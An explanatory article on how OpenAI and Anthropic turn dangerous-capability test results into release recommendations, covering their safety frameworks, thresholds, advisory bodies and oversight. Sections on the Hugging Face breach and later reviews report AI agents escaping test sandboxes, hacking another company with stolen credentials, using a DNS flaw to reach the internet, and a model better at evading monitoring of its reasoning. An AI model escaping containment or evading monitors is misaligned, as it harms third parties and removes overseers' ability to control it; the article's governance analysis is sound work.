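# How AI companies turn safety test results into release recommendations for their leaders

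## What is decided when a new AI model is ready, and who advises whom?

Before an AI company releases one of its most capable models, its staff test the model for dangerous abilities and judge whether the company's protections are strong enough. They then draw on a large body of test results to advise the chief executive whether to release the model, limit it, delay it or hold it back. This advice is called the release recommendation.

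When deciding whether to release a model, companies mostly follow rules they write themselves, called safety frameworks. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first version of its framework in September 2023; the current version is the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has an equivalent called the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The practice spread after an international AI summit in Seoul in 2024, and *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) covers twelve companies. Governments have begun to build on these documents. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to comply with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

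### From test scores to remaining risk

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as OpenAI's Astra in September 2026. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it tends to behave. OpenAI, for example, tests whether a model gives useful help across the stages of making a biological weapon, including troubleshooting laboratory work. Many evaluations run automatically, and staff decide in advance what score will count as a warning. If they need more evidence, they can use slower methods, such as laboratory studies or sessions in which specialists try to get harmful help from the model.

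Elicitation is the effort that testers put into drawing out a model's full ability. OpenAI's rule for misuse testing is to use a version of the model that almost never refuses, at its strongest settings, with the best supporting software available. Weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is, because a determined criminal may try harder than the testers did. OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation, however thorough, as a lower bound on what people may later get the model to do.

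Test results mean little to an executive without a threshold to compare them with. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, defined in advance, at which a company says stronger protections are needed. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology if it can give a novice, someone with only basic technical training, meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. That help is judged against what the novice could have done with the tools available in 2021.

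A finding that a model is below a threshold is called a rule-out. OpenAI explains in its governance framework that some evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but that passing them does not show that it has. OpenAI reports that it has sometimes treated a model as having reached a threshold because it could not rule this out. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but conceded that confident rule-outs were getting harder and rested on more subjective assessments than it would like. Instead of relying on those assessments alone, it published a separate report on the risk of sabotage by the model. "Below threshold" in an executive's summary may therefore mean that the model was below the threshold by a wide margin on a good test, or that colleagues made a judgement call.

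Safeguards are measures that reduce the risk from a model, such as training it to refuse harmful requests, monitoring its users, limiting who gets access, and protecting its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft. Another example is a classifier, a second AI system that blocks answers about biological weapons before they reach the user.

Residual risk is the risk judged to remain once the safeguards are in place, for example the chance that a patient attacker gets past both the refusals and the monitoring. OpenAI's test for High models is whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Its Preparedness Framework sets no probability above which the risk of such harm is too high. Anthropic commits to explaining whether the benefits of its models justify the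 risks, which is also a matter of judgement. Most of the arguments over release recommendations are about who makes these judgements and on what information.

Outsiders mostly learn about this from the system card, the public safety report that a company releases with a model. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, for example, Anthropic discusses how difficult it is to rule out the research threshold.

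### The decisions that evaluations inform

Leaders make other decisions about a model before they decide whether to release it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. External deployment can be limited or general, so leaders face four decisions: whether to continue the research, whether to deploy the model internally, whether to deploy it externally on a limited basis, and whether to make it generally available.

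The earliest decision is whether to continue training. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, this question arises at the "Critical" threshold, which is above High and requires safeguards during development whether or not OpenAI plans to release anything. OpenAI widened the question after July 2026, when its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (eWeek, 2026) reports that by August OpenAI had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding success at tasks). In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of this kind. Ideally, this would be a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by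 evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

The next stage is internal use. Employees give the new model real work and access to code and internal systems, so the concern shifts from malicious customers to the model's own behaviour. OpenAI requires safeguards against misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) before large-scale internal use of a model at the High threshold in cybersecurity. Anthropic has committed to publishing an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than any it has analysed publicly. The public can therefore learn of such a model weeks after staff started using it.

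Limited release gives only selected users access to a model or to its riskiest abilities. The company may check their identity, cap how much they can use the model, or widen the group in steps while it watches for abuse. Anthropic similarly exempts trusted users from some of its classifiers. Limited release lets a safety team recommend narrower conditions where it would otherwise have to advise against release.

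General release opens the model to the public, and crossing a threshold does not by itself rule it out. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) announced that Astra met the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI required stronger safeguards and proceeded towards release. It held back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, saying it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Publishing a model's weights is the hardest form of release to undo, because a company can shut off its own service but cannot recall copies.

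Any of these decisions can be revisited. Under the Preparedness Framework, a significant change to an existing model's conditions of use, such as letting customers train it further, can lead to another review.

### Who recommends, who decides and who oversees

Release advice starts with the people who run the tests. In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) described a preparedness team that measures dangerous capabilities, alongside other teams that work on the model's behaviour and on misuse. Anthropic's subject experts assess the risks and draft the report. These people know best how far to trust each result, but they usually have the least say over the launch.

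Safety test findings go to senior staff for internal review. At OpenAI, a standing Safety Advisory Group does this and can recommend release, ask for more tests or propose tighter conditions. Anthropic's published policy has no equivalent committee. Staff comment on the draft, and their comments go to the company's leaders with it.

The chief executive then decides, either alone or with a designated officer. At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone the chief executive names makes the decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive makes it with the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. The board of directors, or one of its committees, oversees them.

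Newspaper accounts often confuse the powers to recommend, decide and oversee. Recommending means giving advice that someone else may reject, as OpenAI's leaders can do with the advisory group's proposals. Deciding means accepting the residual risk on the company's behalf and choosing whether to go ahead. Overseeing means examining how others decide, asking for information and, where the rules allow, stepping in. OpenAI's board, for example, can reverse a decision by the company's leaders. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer ordinarily approve a risk report before sharing it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects part of the board. The board and the trust must explicitly approve in advance only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar dangers anyway.

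A statement that "the safety committee reviewed the model" could mean that the committee had a veto and didn't use it, that it gave advice the chief executive ignored, or that it was briefed after the decision. Overseers also depend on the people they oversee for information. When OpenAI made its board's Safety and Security Committee independent, it arranged for company leadership to brief the committee on the safety evaluations for major releases. The directors who could stop a launch may therefore hear the test results from an executive who wants it to go ahead.

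### What leaders read and what the public reads

OpenAI staff compile test results into a Capabilities Report. If a model needs safeguards, a Safeguards Report describes how well they work, what risk remains and where the information is weak. The company has also committed to recording the advisory group's decision and reasoning. Employees may ask for a summary, with limits on sensitive material.

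OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing, the results in each category of risk, its reasoning for the deployment decision and, for models beyond the High threshold, information about the safeguards. It reserves the right to redact or summarise this information to protect trade secrets or safety. It does not promise to publish the advisory group's recommendation, so a system card could include every promised item without revealing that the leaders had done something different from what the group advised.

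Anthropic reports on safety in two public documents. A system card comes with a model. A Risk Report appears every three to six months and covers all of the company's public models, plus some that only employees use, so a new model may not have its own Risk Report on launch day. At least 200 employees see the unredacted Risk Report, other staff see a version with minimal redactions, and the public sees a version in which Anthropic must disclose that each redaction exists. The chief executive, the board and the trust also receive the internal feedback on the draft, where disagreement would probably appear. Anthropic's policy does not commit the company to publishing that feedback.

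### How outsiders know anything about the internal side

The internal memos are almost never public, so any account of them rests on indirect evidence, and some kinds deserve more trust than others.

Published policies are the easiest evidence to check. They set out who is supposed to advise, decide and oversee, and outsiders can hold a company to them, but they don't show whether anyone followed them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* applies 65 criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, to assess what companies have committed to do, not how they behave. Policies also change quickly. Anthropic's policy went through nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, and OpenAI was preparing a new version of its own in August 2026, so anyone claiming that a company broke its rules has to start from the version in force at the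 time.

Published reports give a closer view of what companies actually do. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its policy and found that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late, and that some tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model try several times and keeping the best answer. Staff had noted the missing techniques in an internal Capability Report. Such an admission is good evidence, since a company has little reason to invent its own lapses. But Anthropic itself chose what to examine and judged that the lapses posed minimal risk.

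Reports by outsiders remove part of that problem. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four organisations, including the evaluators METR and Apollo Research, would examine models and safeguards from inside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists unreleased models, source code and conversations with researchers among the things assessors may see. Their freedom to publish has limits, though. Apollo's terms, quoted in the blogger thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, let OpenAI ask for redactions of confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unwelcome. Apollo can publish what employees told it only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish the point independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

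Sworn testimony is a different kind of evidence, because a witness who lies risks prosecution and lawyers or legislators can press for detail. It can reveal private meetings and messages that no company would publish, but it is still one person's memory and is limited by the questions asked. The complaint that opens a lawsuit is weaker evidence, though journalists may call both "court documents", because it sets out what one side hopes to prove. In California's November 2026 suit against OpenAI, for example, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged an internal culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. OpenAI, in a general account of its practices from the same month, maintains that its new requirements slow the pace of releases and give it more confidence to proceed safely. Neither statement establishes what happened before any particular launch.

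Former staff who speak under their own names can describe what a policy leaves out, such as how much time testers had or how a meeting went. Readers can check what job the person held and when they left, and the company can respond. Their inside knowledge ends when they leave, and they may have a grievance, shares in the company or a job with a competitor. Contracts also affect who speaks. Anthropic has promised not to impose non-disparagement terms that could stop former employees from publicly raising safety concerns.

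Unnamed sources are the hardest to weigh, but they are sometimes the only ones available, particularly for an ongoing dispute. A reader cannot tell whether the source attended the meeting or heard about it secondhand, and has to rely on the journalist's care. Such a report is stronger when several people confirm it separately, when the reporter has seen documents, or when the company confirms the event and disputes only what it meant. If the company flatly denies the report, the reader cannot tell which account is right until a document or a named witness turns up.

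## How does OpenAI turn test results into a recommendation?

OpenAI first published its procedure, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, on 18 December 2023. Staff were to turn test results into grades, which determined whether the company could release a model. In April 2025 OpenAI replaced the grades with written reports and a committee's judgement. As far as the public record shows, this second version still governs releases, although OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting it.

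### The 2023 scorecard

A preparedness team was to grade each model low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), persuasion, and autonomy, meaning how well a model could act and sustain itself without human direction. Each area had a pre-mitigation grade and a post-mitigation grade. For the first, staff tested the model without protections, including versions they had trained specially for the misuse being tested. For the second, they repeated the tests with the protections in place.

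The two grades appeared side by side on a scorecard. OpenAI published a mock-up with letters in place of the percentages. In it, an imaginary model gets a "medium" for persuasion before mitigation, because it writes about as persuasively as a typical newspaper opinion piece, and a "low" afterwards, because the protections make it only as persuasive as a poor article.

OpenAI could release a model only if its post-mitigation grades were medium or lower, and could continue developing it only if they were high or lower. Anyone with the scorecard could apply that rule, but assigning the grades took judgement, and OpenAI called its levels speculative. It also suggested that limiting a model to trusted users might count as a mitigation, which could lower a model's grade without any change to the model itself.

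The preparedness team was to send a monthly report to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), the company's leaders and the board. The SAG's chair would forward each case to the leaders with draft next steps and the reasons for them, and copy in the board. The leaders would decide, and the board could overrule them.

In the change log of version 2, OpenAI later called the scorecard's central method, re-running capability tests on the protected model, a "flawed approach" to checking whether protections work. For example, a model trained to refuse dangerous questions will do badly on a test full of them, even if a patient attacker could persuade it to answer.

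### Two thresholds instead of four grades

Version 2 dropped the low and medium levels, leaving High and Critical. OpenAI explained that the dropped levels had played no part in its operations, which is odd, since its 2023 release rule depended on the "medium" level. A model at High significantly increases existing dangers, and a model at Critical could bring an unprecedented kind of threat.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented the revision as a sharper focus on the most important risks. The revision also shortened the list of risks OpenAI tracks. OpenAI now tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without frontier AI, and either immediate or impossible to undo. Persuasion did not meet those criteria, and OpenAI now handles it through its usage policies. Nuclear and radiological weapons moved to a list of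 subjects for further research. The SAG therefore no longer has to make a finding on persuasion or on nuclear and radiological weapons before a launch. AI self-improvement, once part of the autonomy category, became a separate category.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives a novice meaningful help in making a known threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new agent, or completes the whole engineering process through connected equipment without a person |
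| Cybersecurity | Automates entire attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems unaided, or devises and runs new kinds of attack from a stated goal |
| AI self-improvement | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running |

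All models at High need tighter security. Models at High in biology or cybersecurity also need safeguards against misuse before outside release, but those at High only in self-improvement do not. If a model reaches Critical in any of the three areas, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls good enough for that level.

### From scores to a finding

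OpenAI first decides whether a model needs review. Every frontier model it plans to release does, and so does any internal-only agent that is substantially more capable than anything before it. A smaller update needs review only if it could plausibly reach a threshold whose risks no existing Safeguards Report addresses. OpenAI ordinarily adds no safety measures for a smaller or specialised version of a model it has already placed below High. The SAG settles doubtful cases.

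Staff then run the automated tests, which OpenAI calls scalable evaluations. Each test has a warning score, called its "indicative threshold". The results go into the Capabilities Report, along with anything staff noticed that should affect how the SAG interprets them. For instance, a note that a test's questions had leaked onto the internet could matter more than the score.

After reading the report, the SAG can find that the model has crossed a capability threshold and recommend the matching safeguards. It can find that the model has not crossed one and recommend no further action. Or it can ask for the slower methods, which OpenAI calls deep dives and which can include evaluations by outside organisations.

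The indicative scores do not bind the SAG. OpenAI says the finding rests on a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, including how sound the tests were. This allows the group to discount a high score from a bad test, but also one that is merely inconvenient.

OpenAI's findings can become firmer as evidence comes in, as happened with Astra, the model it released in September 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, based on expert assessments and evaluations from the previous few days. It then ran more tests, and on 1 September it said it now believed that Astra met the critical threshold. The earlier, precautionary finding gave staff more than three weeks to tighten controls while the evidence was still coming in.

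### Safeguards and residual risk

For a model at or near a threshold, staff first list the ways the proposed release could lead to severe harm. For each one, they choose safeguards, a way to measure how well those safeguards work, and a pass mark. They treat malicious users and misaligned models as separate problems.

OpenAI accepts three kinds of claim about protection against malicious users: that they won't be able to get dangerous help from the model, that monitoring will catch them before the harm grows too large, or that only trustworthy people will have access. The evidence might be how much effort specialists needed to get past the model's refusals, or how quickly staff fixed the last known way around them. To address the risk of misalignment, staff can argue that the model cannot carry out long tasks alone, that it reliably follows instructions or human values, that people and other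 AI systems will catch any misbehavior in time, or that it has no access to anything it could use to do damage.

All of this goes into the Safeguards Report. The SAG weighs the report against the capability finding and the threat model, which is the company's account of how the harm would happen, and decides whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

Version 2 relies mainly on that phrase, and outside readers noticed how little backs it up. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the blog ailabwatch judged the new version clearly better than the old, with a more sensible account of how tests and protections fit together. It also praised the attention to misalignment during internal use, which the 2023 version had covered in a single sentence. But it pointed out that the sections on safeguards set no level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of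 a commitment".

The framework's text supports this criticism. Staff must choose a pass mark for each safeguard, but OpenAI doesn't say how high to set it, and it describes its lists of safeguards and tests as illustrations. Two launches could therefore both satisfy the framework with very different chances of failure. The 2023 rule required a model to reach a named grade, although that grade was based on a test that OpenAI now rejects.

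### What the recommendation has to contain

For each launch, the SAG must give the company's leaders possible next steps, any risks that apply, and its reasoning. OpenAI does not ask the group to estimate the probability of severe harm, list the alternatives it rejected, or say what evidence would change its mind. It does tell the group to keep any further demands "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk, so the group has to justify a delay more carefully than a release.

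To meet a legal requirement, OpenAI committed in its May 2026 governance framework to documenting why a model's risks are acceptable, drawing on the SAG's recommendations and, where available, outside experts. The justification must include foreseeable conditions that would make it no longer valid. For example, a company might write that it accepts the risk as long as nobody finds a general way past the model's refusals. Such conditions give staff something to check after launch, which the SAG's recommendation need not do.

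The governance framework covers smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework does. It includes a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage, which is far below the Preparedness Framework's threshold for severe harm. A model could therefore raise a concern under the governance framework that the Preparedness Framework doesn't cover.

The chief executive or their designee approves or rejects the recommendation and is also responsible for funding the safeguards. If the SAG asks for another month of work on monitoring, the same person decides whether to wait and controls the staff and computing power that would shorten the wait.

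### Disagreement and urgent cases

When members of the SAG disagree, the chair decides. OpenAI has no rule that anyone must record a dissent or pass it on. A chief executive could therefore receive a recommendation to release without learning that half the group had opposed it, though the chair could choose to mention this.

Employees outside the group can now ask only for a summary, whereas in 2023 OpenAI said that reports and decisions would be visible inside the company, with redactions where needed. An employee who thinks the company has broken the framework can report it under OpenAI's policy for raising concerns, and OpenAI has committed to tracking and investigating such reports. This process suits complaints about broken rules better than a tester's view that the SAG misread the evidence, although OpenAI also accepts concerns about how staff carry out the framework.

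OpenAI has a fast track for responding to severe risks that develop quickly, for example because researchers discover a much better way of drawing out a model's abilities. The company can ask the SAG to process the report urgently, and the chair works with the company's leaders on an immediate response. In a worked example in the 2023 document, a new prompting technique leads staff to forecast a critical cyber model within six months, and the fast track leads to a halt in training until protections are ready. OpenAI did not set a deadline for the fast track in either version, or specify how much evidence the group could do without.

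Leaders can also decide without the SAG's participation, because under both versions the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". This stops a slow committee, or a few members who refuse to reach a view, from blocking a launch. A launch without any SAG recommendation would therefore not necessarily break the rules. OpenAI does not say that leaders must record their reasons for launching without one.

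### When a competitor takes more risk

OpenAI may also adjust its own requirements in an area if another developer releases a model at High or Critical there without comparable safeguards. It reasons that such a release would raise the danger to the world whatever OpenAI did, so strict safeguards at OpenAI would achieve less. To make the adjustment, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the competitor has done, judge that the change will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and acknowledge the adjustment publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's and share information to support its claim that they are.

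The argument for the clause is that a careful company gains little by withholding what anyone can get elsewhere. But every developer can reason the same way, and each one that relaxes its safeguards gives the next an excuse to do the same. OpenAI's requirement that its safeguards stay "more protective" than the other developer's slows this process but doesn't stop it, because safeguards that are better than very weak ones may still be weak. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI doesn't require special approval from directors to use this argument, and relies on publicity instead.

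Competitors can also affect a recommendation less visibly. When the SAG judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other things, the baseline risk from other companies' models. OpenAI doesn't require itself to publicly acknowledge doing this. The SAG and the leaders have to decide for themselves when taking a rival's model into account becomes adjusting the safeguards because of it.

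### Who sits on the Safety Advisory Group

OpenAI describes the SAG as a cross-functional group of its own leaders. The company's leadership appoints the members and the chair. Members serve for one year and can be reappointed, and OpenAI expects the chair to rotate. Neither version of the framework names any members, gives the group's size, or lists the departments it must include. So a reader of a system card can't tell whether the people who advised on the launch came mostly from safety research or from product teams.

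OpenAI has also loosened the board's connection to the group. In 2023 it said leaders would consult the board on appointments and directors would receive documents without having to ask. Version 2 leaves out both assurances and lets the board's Safety and Security Committee observe the process and demand reports.

Leaders choose the SAG's members and chair and can proceed without it, so its influence depends on how seriously they take it. This is normal for an advisory body, and a company's internal finance committee works in much the same way, but outside auditors check the accounts afterwards. In 2023 OpenAI promised independent audits of its scorecard evaluations. Under version 2, it will work with outside evaluators if it decides that a launch warrants deeper testing and they are available. The SAG may also seek independent opinions.

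### The Hugging Face breach

The Associated Press article *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that an OpenAI system escaped from an isolated test environment, or sandbox, during testing in July 2026. It then hacked into Hugging Face using stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, describes an attack of about two and a half days by hundreds of agents running on experimental models. According to the complaint, OpenAI leaves out or removes protections when it experiments with models, and it ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had already got out. The state also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies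 and has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The state makes these allegations "on information and belief", and no court has tested them. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major lab has identified, and that OpenAI has published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards.

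The breach exposed a gap in the review process. The SAG makes recommendations about proposed deployments, and this model was still experimental. Version 2 lets staff choose a checkpoint for review during development if they expect severe risk before release, and it requires safeguards during development for Critical models. But OpenAI does not require the SAG to approve the environment in which staff test a model with its refusals turned off. In April 2025, OpenAI had written that a model with strong cyber skills and the ability to act alone for long periods might get past sandboxes and monitoring, and so undermine the company's ability to track every other risk.

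OpenAI has called the attack a "warning shot". It announced changes in response, including stronger controls on agents, more isolated test environments and more spending on stopping misaligned behaviour quickly, according to *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026).

### The preparedness team and the summer reorganisation

In August the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). OpenAI's Preparedness Framework doesn't settle the dispute. The 2023 version assigned duties to the team by name, but version 2 doesn't assign the tests to any particular team, so OpenAI could move the staff elsewhere without violating it. The May 2026 governance framework does list a Head of Preparedness among the people who may propose changes to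 that document.

By August, research and safety also shared a vice-president, Amelia Glaese. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes her on training runs that did not yet meet the company's new requirements. However long it took to fix them, she said, "that's how long people are unable to proceed with their workloads".

Combining the two jobs could give safety staff earlier influence. A reviewer who works beside the researchers can ask for changes while they are still easy to make, whereas one who first sees a finished model can do little except delay the launch. Glaese's remark fits this reading because she was describing research that had stopped until it met a safety standard.

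It could also make the staff less independent. If the people who test a model answer to an executive responsible for building it, they may find it harder to write a Capabilities Report that delays the project. The SAG would be a poor defence against this, since it depends on those reports and the company's leaders choose its members. Glaese spoke a few weeks after a serious breach, when any head of safety would have had unusual power to stop work, so her statement is weak evidence of how the arrangement works in an ordinary month. A better test would be a launch that her researchers wanted and her safety staff opposed.

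### The rewrite and the new reviews

OpenAI announced in mid-August that it would rewrite its Preparedness Framework. According to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, the company said its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that it had largely drawn up in 2023. OpenAI described the change as part of a wider tightening of standards and not solely a response to the Hugging Face breach. It promised to introduce safeguards earlier, monitor models throughout development, and use more computing power to understand how they reason. The monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

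Tighter controls did not prevent another escape. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, reports that on 20 September a model in training used a flaw in the configuration of DNS, the internet's address system, to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

OpenAI's September guidelines for documenting the safety of training runs cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of incidents in which a model misbehaves. OpenAI said it was still working on a framework to codify them. Documentation of this kind would move the review much earlier. Under version 2, the SAG compares a model with a proposed release, whereas a safety case for training would have to justify continuing the run before anyone knows what the finished model can do.

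OpenAI described the controls at each stage more fully on 18 November. According to IT之家, frontier training environments no longer connect to the live internet during research, and several layers of isolation surround them. A system called Control Room can stop further output from a research job within 35 seconds of an order to halt. It is built into the infrastructure that runs the models, so research teams don't each have to build their own off switch. Once employees start using a model, it may have access to the wider internet and the company's messages and code, so isolation protects less. OpenAI then relies more on the model's alignment and on live monitoring for attempts to get round restrictions or send out sensitive data. OpenAI treats outside release as the stage where it has to guard against misuse and misalignment on a large scale.

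These controls go beyond version 2, but there is no public sign that OpenAI had finished the rewrite by the end of November 2026. When OpenAI declared Astra Critical on 1 September, it still linked to the April 2025 announcement as its framework. A later system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, uses the same High and Critical labels, but this is weaker evidence because a new version might well keep them.

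The delay matters because OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level, and that development at that level should halt until it had specified adequate safeguards. It paused much of its work on Astra in August and specified the required safeguards in its September announcement. That may satisfy the rule on halting development, since OpenAI never said where it would specify the safeguards or who would have to approve them. It also means the company set its standard for Critical models while it had one waiting for release.

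On 30 November OpenAI called for shared industry standards that would require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports that OpenAI would base the thresholds mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures general ability with a single number, while each of OpenAI's present thresholds describes a particular danger. OpenAI would make passing the first new threshold depend on whether people can still monitor the models. In its system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, as quoted by thezvi, OpenAI reports that the model is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring of its written reasoning in some tests.

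## How does Anthropic turn test results into a recommendation?

At Anthropic, staff write a report on the model, and chief executive Dario Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) act on it. From October 2024 to February 2026, under version 2 of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, staff mainly had to show whether a model was safely below the next capability threshold. Under version 3, they estimate how much risk Anthropic's models pose overall, and the company explains why it is going ahead.

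### Testing a model under version 2

Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. The baseline, ASL-2, included training models to refuse harmful requests and securing them well enough to stop most opportunistic thieves. Anthropic designed ASL-3 to withstand persistent attempts to misuse a model, and to keep criminals, terrorist groups and most other attackers from stealing its weights. A model that reached any of the four capability thresholds listed in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) needed a higher level.

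| Threshold | What the model could do | What Anthropic would then need |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN-3 | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | ASL-3 protection against misuse and theft |
| CBRN-4 | Substantially help the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state | Probably ASL-4, which Anthropic had not yet defined |
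| AI R&D-4 | Do all the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at Anthropic | ASL-3 protection against theft, and a written case that it had reduced the risks of misalignment to acceptable levels |
| AI R&D-5 | Dramatically speed up AI progress | At least ASL-4 protection against theft, and probably a written case |

Staff tested a new model in full if a preliminary assessment found it "notably more capable" than the last model they had fully tested. A model met this standard if its scores on risk-related tests had improved as much as they would with four times the training computation, or if six months of improvements in prompts, tools and fine-tuning had accumulated. The Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) could also order full testing at any time.

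In the full assessment, staff had to show that the model was unlikely to reach a threshold, even with foreseeable improvements by outsiders. They mapped the most likely and most damaging ways someone could misuse such a model, then designed tests to show whether it had the necessary skills. They tested versions without safety training, assuming that attackers might steal the weights or get past the refusals. They also informally forecast how much better the model would do by the next round of testing. Anthropic aimed to finish the tests and reach a decision within about a month.

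If staff could not show that a model was below the threshold, Anthropic would treat the model as having crossed it. Testers could therefore trigger stronger safeguards by concluding that they could not rule out a danger, even if the tests had not found one.

### From the report to the decision

Staff put their findings in a Capability Report, which also had to include a recommendation on deployment. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decided whether the model was far enough below the thresholds and whether to release it.

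Experts inside and outside the company commented on the report and on the two executives' conclusions. These comments were usually meant to improve the method for next time. For high-stakes issues, Anthropic would "likely" ask for them before the decision, but this wasn't guaranteed. A tester who disagreed might be heard only after the launch was settled. Before going ahead, the executives had to share their decision, the report and the feedback with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but they didn't need either body's approval.

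If the model had crossed a threshold, staff also wrote a Safeguards Report. For misuse, they had to show that attackers with realistic resources were very unlikely to get dangerous help consistently, and that the company would quickly find and fix new ways around its protections. For theft, they had to plan audits of the security programme. Anthropic expected that programme to occupy roughly 5–10% of its employees. The same two executives decided whether the evidence was good enough, and had to reapprove the safeguards at least once a year.

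When ASL-3 safeguards weren't ready, the executives could approve temporary measures that gave the same level of assurance, such as sending questions about a dangerous subject to a weaker model. If several measures were safe enough, Anthropic would choose the one that changed its customers' experience least. If none was safe enough, it would withdraw the model or, when the problem was security, delete the weights. It would also pause training models at least as capable until their weights were secure. Anthropic expected to need these stronger restrictions only rarely.

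### Who has been Responsible Scaling Officer?

The first RSO was Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder. Another co-founder, Jared Kaplan, took over in October 2024. McCandlish held the post again by November 2026, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

Under version 2, the RSO approved training and release decisions, interpreted the policy when its meaning was unclear, and made sure staff had the resources to carry it out. He also received reports that the company had broken its rules, and had to tell the board promptly about any breach that posed a material risk. Staff could make these reports anonymously, and could send reports about the RSO's conduct to members of the board instead.

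Both holders have been insiders. McCandlish is also Anthropic's chief architect, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. He probably understands the test results better than an outside appointee would, but he also helps build the models whose release he approves.

### Why Anthropic rewrote the policy

Anthropic adopted version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February 2026. When it announced *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), it argued that parts of the old approach had worked. It said the ASL-3 requirements had pushed staff to build better classifiers for blocking dangerous chemical and biological content, and that it had put the ASL-3 safeguards in place in May 2025 for the models that needed them.

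But the thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Anthropic could see that a model was approaching a threshold but couldn't tell whether it had crossed it. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so staff could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those results didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still unclear, and stronger models are available by the time such trials finish.

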